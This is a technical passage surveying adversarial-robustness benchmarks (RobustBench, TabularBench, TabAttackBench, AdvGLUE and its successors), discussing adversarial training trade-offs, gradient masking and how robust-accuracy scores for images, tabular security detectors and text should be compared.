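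Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on clean images. With the method that *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* proposes, clean accuracy was 89.0% for networks trained at ε = 2/255, 79.8% at 8/255 and 71.1% at 12/255. One reason is that the network has to stop relying on non-robust features, like the faint textures described earlier. Suppose a certain patch of fur is on average 0.06 brighter in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs. That difference helps on clean images. But with ε = 0.05, an attacker can darken the patch on cats and brighten it on dogs until it is 0.04 brighter on dogs, so a network that relies on it would do worse on attacked images than one that ignores it.

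The third drawback is that a network trained on one kind of attack may not withstand others, which a test with the training attack will not reveal. Training on small changes to every pixel, for example, does not necessarily protect against a large change to a few pixels, or a rotation. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a benchmark called MultiRobustBench tested 16 defended models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When an attacker could choose whichever attack worked best, accuracy was worse than random guessing. Tamber and colleagues also found that training text scoring models on inserted sentences gave no protection against word swaps.

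### RobustBench and the record for images

RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, began in 2020, when there were already more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness and little agreement about which methods worked. It tests every network with AutoAttack. Its organisers say adaptive attacks are valuable but very time-consuming and impossible to standardise. They therefore restrict which networks can enter.

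To be ranked, a network must have gradients that are generally not zero, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while it classifies. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust, unless they come with a proof. The organisers also accept outside results from adaptive attacks, and they rank each network by the lowest accuracy anybody has found for it.

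The best-known ranking is for CIFAR-10, where an attack may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The table shows how the record has changed over time, and its latest entry comes from the RobustBench list as of 2 April 2026.

| Network | Clean images | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
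| Best in April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The record-holder comes from a paper presented in 2024, and no other model on the list had beaten it in almost two years. Its developers trained it on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in CIFAR-10's training set. It is also much larger than the undefended network in the table, so the small gap in clean accuracy between them does not mean that networks can now be made robust with almost no trade-off.

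The record-holding model misclassifies 632 of 10,000 test images without any attack and another 1,997 when an attacker may change each pixel barely noticeably. That is a great improvement on an undefended network, which misclassifies every image under such an attack, but it is still a poor result for a set of small pictures in ten classes that researchers have worked on for a decade.

The second-place entry shows why the ranking should keep accepting adaptive attacks. Its developers took the record-holding network and added MeanSparse, an operation that removes small variations inside the network. Under AutoAttack, accuracy seemed to rise to 75.28%. An adaptive attack that used a smooth replacement for MeanSparse when computing gradients lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the network without MeanSparse. Another network with MeanSparse likewise fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the original's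 71.07%. Both entries had met the ranking's conditions, so the rules reduce the problem of gradient masking but do not remove it.

### TabularBench

In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) set out to do for tables what RobustBench does for images. They trained more than 200 neural networks of five designs, with and without adversarial training and with and without synthetic training data. The networks covered five tasks: detecting botnet traffic, phishing addresses and malware, deciding on loans, and predicting whether patients in intensive care will survive. They attacked each network with CAA, their constrained attack described earlier.

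Simonetto and colleagues alter only records from the class that an attacker would want to disguise, such as botnet traffic, and measure the share that the model still catches. They call this accuracy, but it is recall on one class. The table gives this recall for ordinary training and then for adversarial training, without synthetic data. The last column gives ordinary accuracy, measured on both harmful and harmless records when there is no attack.

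| Data and model | Caught, no attack | Caught, under attack | Overall accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1% → 95.1% | 40.8% → 94.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 99.9% → 99.3% |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% → 93.9% | 8.9% → 56.7% | 94.0% → 93.1% |
| Phishing, RLN | 94.4% → 95.2% | 10.8% → 56.2% | 94.5% → 93.3% |
| Phishing, VIME | 92.5% → 93.4% | 49.5% → 69.8% | 92.8% → 92.5% |
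| Phishing, STG | 93.3% → 94.3% | 58.0% → 90.0% | 92.0% → 86.2% |
| Phishing, TabNet | 93.4% → 99.5% | 11.0% → 91.8% | 94.6% → 70.0% |

Adversarial training worked best for VIME on botnet traffic. An attacker could get more than half of the botnet records past the model before adversarial training and hardly any afterwards, with no visible loss of accuracy on unmodified data. TabTransformer's detection rate for phishing addresses under attack rose by almost as many percentage points, but only to 56.7%, so more than two in five would still get through.

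TabNet scores highest of the phishing detectors after training, largely because it labels most addresses as phishing. Half of the addresses in the data are legitimate, so if it caught 99.4% of phishing with an overall accuracy of 70.0%, it also flagged about 59% of the legitimate ones, too many for a practical filter. STG did better despite its slightly lower score, catching 90.0% of phishing under attack with an overall accuracy of 86.2%.

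On botnet traffic, TabNet failed in the opposite direction and called nearly everything harmless. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, because over 99% of the records are harmless. The most extreme case was a VIME model for botnet traffic, trained with attacks and with synthetic records from one generator. It caught 100% of the botnet records under attack but had an overall accuracy of 0.7%, so it must have flagged every record. It would have ranked first on robustness alone, but Simonetto and colleagues leave collapsed models like this one out of their main comparison.

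Simonetto and colleagues' table includes exceptions to their claim that adversarial training improved robustness "for all the cases". On loan applications, the STG model identified 53.6% of the relevant cases under attack after ordinary training, but only 12.1% after adversarial training. Most of that drop was not due to the attack, because the retrained model identified only 15.6% of those cases even without one.

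Simonetto and colleagues also describe the malware detectors as completely robust, with or without adversarial training. This may be true, but an attack whose search works poorly in a very large space would produce the same scores. The malware data have 24,222 features, and the researchers call the data hard to attack. CAA's evolutionary search ran for 100 rounds, which had been too few to break one of the botnet detectors, with only 756 features.

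Synthetic data helped some models and made others much worse. The simplest method, Cutmix, builds a new record from half the features of each of two records in the same class, and it was the best choice more often than any of the elaborate generators. On phishing addresses, the best models trained with both attacks and synthetic data were more robust to larger changes. When the attack had ten times its usual budget, TabNet trained this way still detected more than 40% of the phishing addresses, while TabNet with adversarial training alone detected none.

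Without an attack, XGBoost, the boosted-tree model, separated the classes slightly better than any of the neural networks on four of the five tasks. Simonetto and colleagues did not attack XGBoost, so the benchmark has no robustness score for the model that many developers would otherwise pick as a detector.

### Why an attack that ignores the rules misleads

Simonetto and colleagues also tested every model against an attack that did not use the rules, and again counted invalid records as caught. The next table compares the two kinds of attack on the phishing detectors after ordinary training.

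| Model | Caught, attack ignores the rules | Caught, attack obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|
| RLN | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| TabTransformer | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| STG | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| VIME | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| TabNet | 29.9% | 11.0% |

A developer who had only the first column would choose RLN, which is second from last in the other column. The attack that ignores the rules did badly against RLN because most of the records it produced were invalid, not because RLN was hard to fool. VIME showed the same effect on botnet traffic, where it stopped every record from the attack that ignored the rules but let through more than half of those from the attack that obeyed them.

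After adversarial training, the two columns differ by at most three percentage points for all five models on phishing. But on loan applications, an adversarially trained VIME model scored 65.5% against the attack that ignored the rules and 10.4% against the one that obeyed them. There seems to be no way to know in advance whether the two scores will be close for a new model, so the test that takes less compute isn't enough on its own, even for defended models.

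Simonetto and colleagues counted invalid records as failed attacks, which made the models look stronger than they were. Many studies of network traffic count them as successful attacks, which can make a detector look weaker than it is.

Some recent defences for network traffic are hard to judge because they rely on attacks that don't enforce the relations between columns. *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training*, from 2025, relies on FGSM, and elShehaby and Matrawy's 2026 case for ReLU networks relies on FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method.

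Vitorino and colleagues (2023) tested tree-based IoT detectors against attacks that respected constraints, but they used the same method to generate the altered records for training and testing. A convincing result for an IoT defence would need an attack that searches within the constraints and that the developers had not used in training.

### A benchmark of the attacks themselves

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) ranks attacks instead of defences. It tests FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's attack against four models on 11 public datasets, none of which contains network traffic. The datasets include census records, electricity prices and wine measurements.

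He and colleagues measured how often each attack succeeded and how noticeable its changes were. To assess noticeability, they counted the altered columns, measured the altered row's distance from the original, checked whether it was an outlier in the dataset, and gave extra weight to changes in columns that normally vary little. The three attacks with an ℓ∞ budget succeeded most often, but their changes were easy to notice. On the census data, nearly all of their altered rows were outliers, compared with 14–34% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 20–46% for DeepFool. The researchers conclude that DeepFool offers the best balance between a high success rate and changes that are hard to notice.

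An adversarial row can sit close to the original and well inside the normal spread of the data, yet be impossible because it breaks a rule that links two columns. None of the four measures would detect this. Against the neural networks, most of the attacks left the one-hot category columns almost untouched, but PGD changed about half of them. He and colleagues credit PGD's projection step with an ability to navigate categories. A simpler explanation is that PGD starts by adding random noise to every column. About half of that noise would push a 0 below 0 or a 1 above 1, and clipping to the allowed range would undo it. The rest would remain, so the random start would alter about half of the category columns without any help from the gradient. The resulting values, such as 0.2 for "married", could not describe a real person.

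Some of the rankings may reflect the settings of the attacks. Against one type of model, the basic iterative method became less successful as its budget grew, with success falling from 100% to about 40% on one dataset. That should not happen, since a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. The decline disappeared when He and colleagues cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20. They did not investigate the settings of Carlini and Wagner's attack in the same way. It ran for only ten steps at each value of its constant, whereas Carlini and Wagner found that about 1,000 were usually enough, so its "highly inconsistent" success in this benchmark is weak evidence against it.

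The success rates also have different baselines. The formula He and colleagues print counts every wrong answer, including those the model would have given without an attack. One of their models was 63.7% accurate on clean data, so an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of about 36%.

### Text benchmarks and the problem of valid examples

The best-known benchmark for text is AdvGLUE, a fixed collection of altered texts that Boxin Wang and colleagues released in 2021. It draws on GLUE, a standard set of English comprehension tasks, such as labelling film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Wang and colleagues applied 14 attack methods, some of which change letters or words while others rewrite or extend whole sentences, and then asked people to check the results. In about 90% of the altered texts, the attack had either changed the meaning or misled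 the human readers too, so Wang and colleagues filtered these out. Morris and colleagues had found a similar problem with synonym attacks a year earlier.

Later benchmarks adapted the idea to chatbots. DecodingTrust, from 2023, includes AdvGLUE++, a successor to AdvGLUE. Simonetto and colleagues list DecodingTrust as the nearest equivalent, for large language models, to their own benchmark. The altered texts in AdvGLUE++ come from attacks on open chat models, because texts that fool an older classifier may not fool a newer system. PromptRobust, from the same year, alters the instruction instead of the text the model has to judge. A developer can use it to see whether "Decide if this review is positive" still works with a typing error, a synonym or an irrelevant phrase added at the end. Its designers also asked people whether the altered instructions kept their meaning.

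A fixed collection has the advantage that people can check each text once and then test every later model on the same valid examples. An attack that generates new texts for each model needs new checks each time, which is why many studies use automatic similarity scores instead.

But a fixed collection is also a weaker attack, because its texts were found by attacking an earlier model and are only transferred to the new one. The new model may do well because it differs from the earlier one, and a fresh search could still find errors within the same limits. Published texts can also end up in training data. Recent evaluations have therefore returned to fresh attacks. Nasr and colleagues (2025) designed attacks for each language-model defence, and Tamber and colleagues (2026) attacked each scoring model separately. Each model then faces different texts, which makes results harder to compare across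 models, and researchers must again check that the new texts keep the original meaning.

### Reading a score

Robust accuracy is 73.71% for photographs, 94.0% for botnet traffic and 56.7% for phishing addresses, but these figures may not be directly comparable. The table below shows what each benchmark measures.

| | RobustBench, CIFAR-10 | TabularBench | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score counts | Images of all ten classes that keep the right label | Records of one class, usually the harmful one, that the model still catches | Altered texts that the model answers correctly |
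| What may change | Every pixel value, by up to 8/255 | Columns within the rules of the data, with a total ℓ2 change of up to 0.5 | Letters, words or sentences, if people agree that the answer stays the same |
| When the attack runs | Anew for each model | Anew for each model | Once, against earlier models |
| Score of a model that always gives the same answer | 10% | 100% or 0%, depending on the answer | About 50% on a balanced task with two answers |

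The last row alone shows that RobustBench and TabularBench scores can't be compared directly. A classifier that labels every photograph a cat scores 10% on RobustBench, while a detector that labels every connection as botnet traffic scores 100% on TabularBench.

The perturbation budgets are not comparable either. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the limit in TabularBench. That does not make the image attack three times as strong, because the distance does not measure how much a photograph or a flow record can change before it becomes something else. Text attacks are limited by a judgement about meaning instead of a distance.

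Even the two TabularBench figures are not directly comparable, although they come from the same attack with the same budget. Spread evenly, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 0.06 in each of the 63 phishing columns, but only about 0.02 in each of the 432 botnet columns that an attacker can change. The botnet data also have 360 rules, compared with 14 for the phishing data. The botnet detector may have scored higher because its task restricts the attacker more, not because its training worked better.

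The consequences of one missed case also differ between domains. A phishing message needs to get past the filter only once to reach its victim. If an infected camera makes many suspicious connections, the detector may miss some of them and still catch the camera, provided that the misses do not all have the same cause.

The percentages are most useful for comparing models on the same data under the same attack, alongside overall accuracy. On phishing addresses, TabTransformer rose from 8.9% to 56.7% after adversarial training, while its overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, which is strong evidence that the training helped. TabNet rose more, from 11.0% to 91.8%, but the trained model blocks most legitimate addresses.
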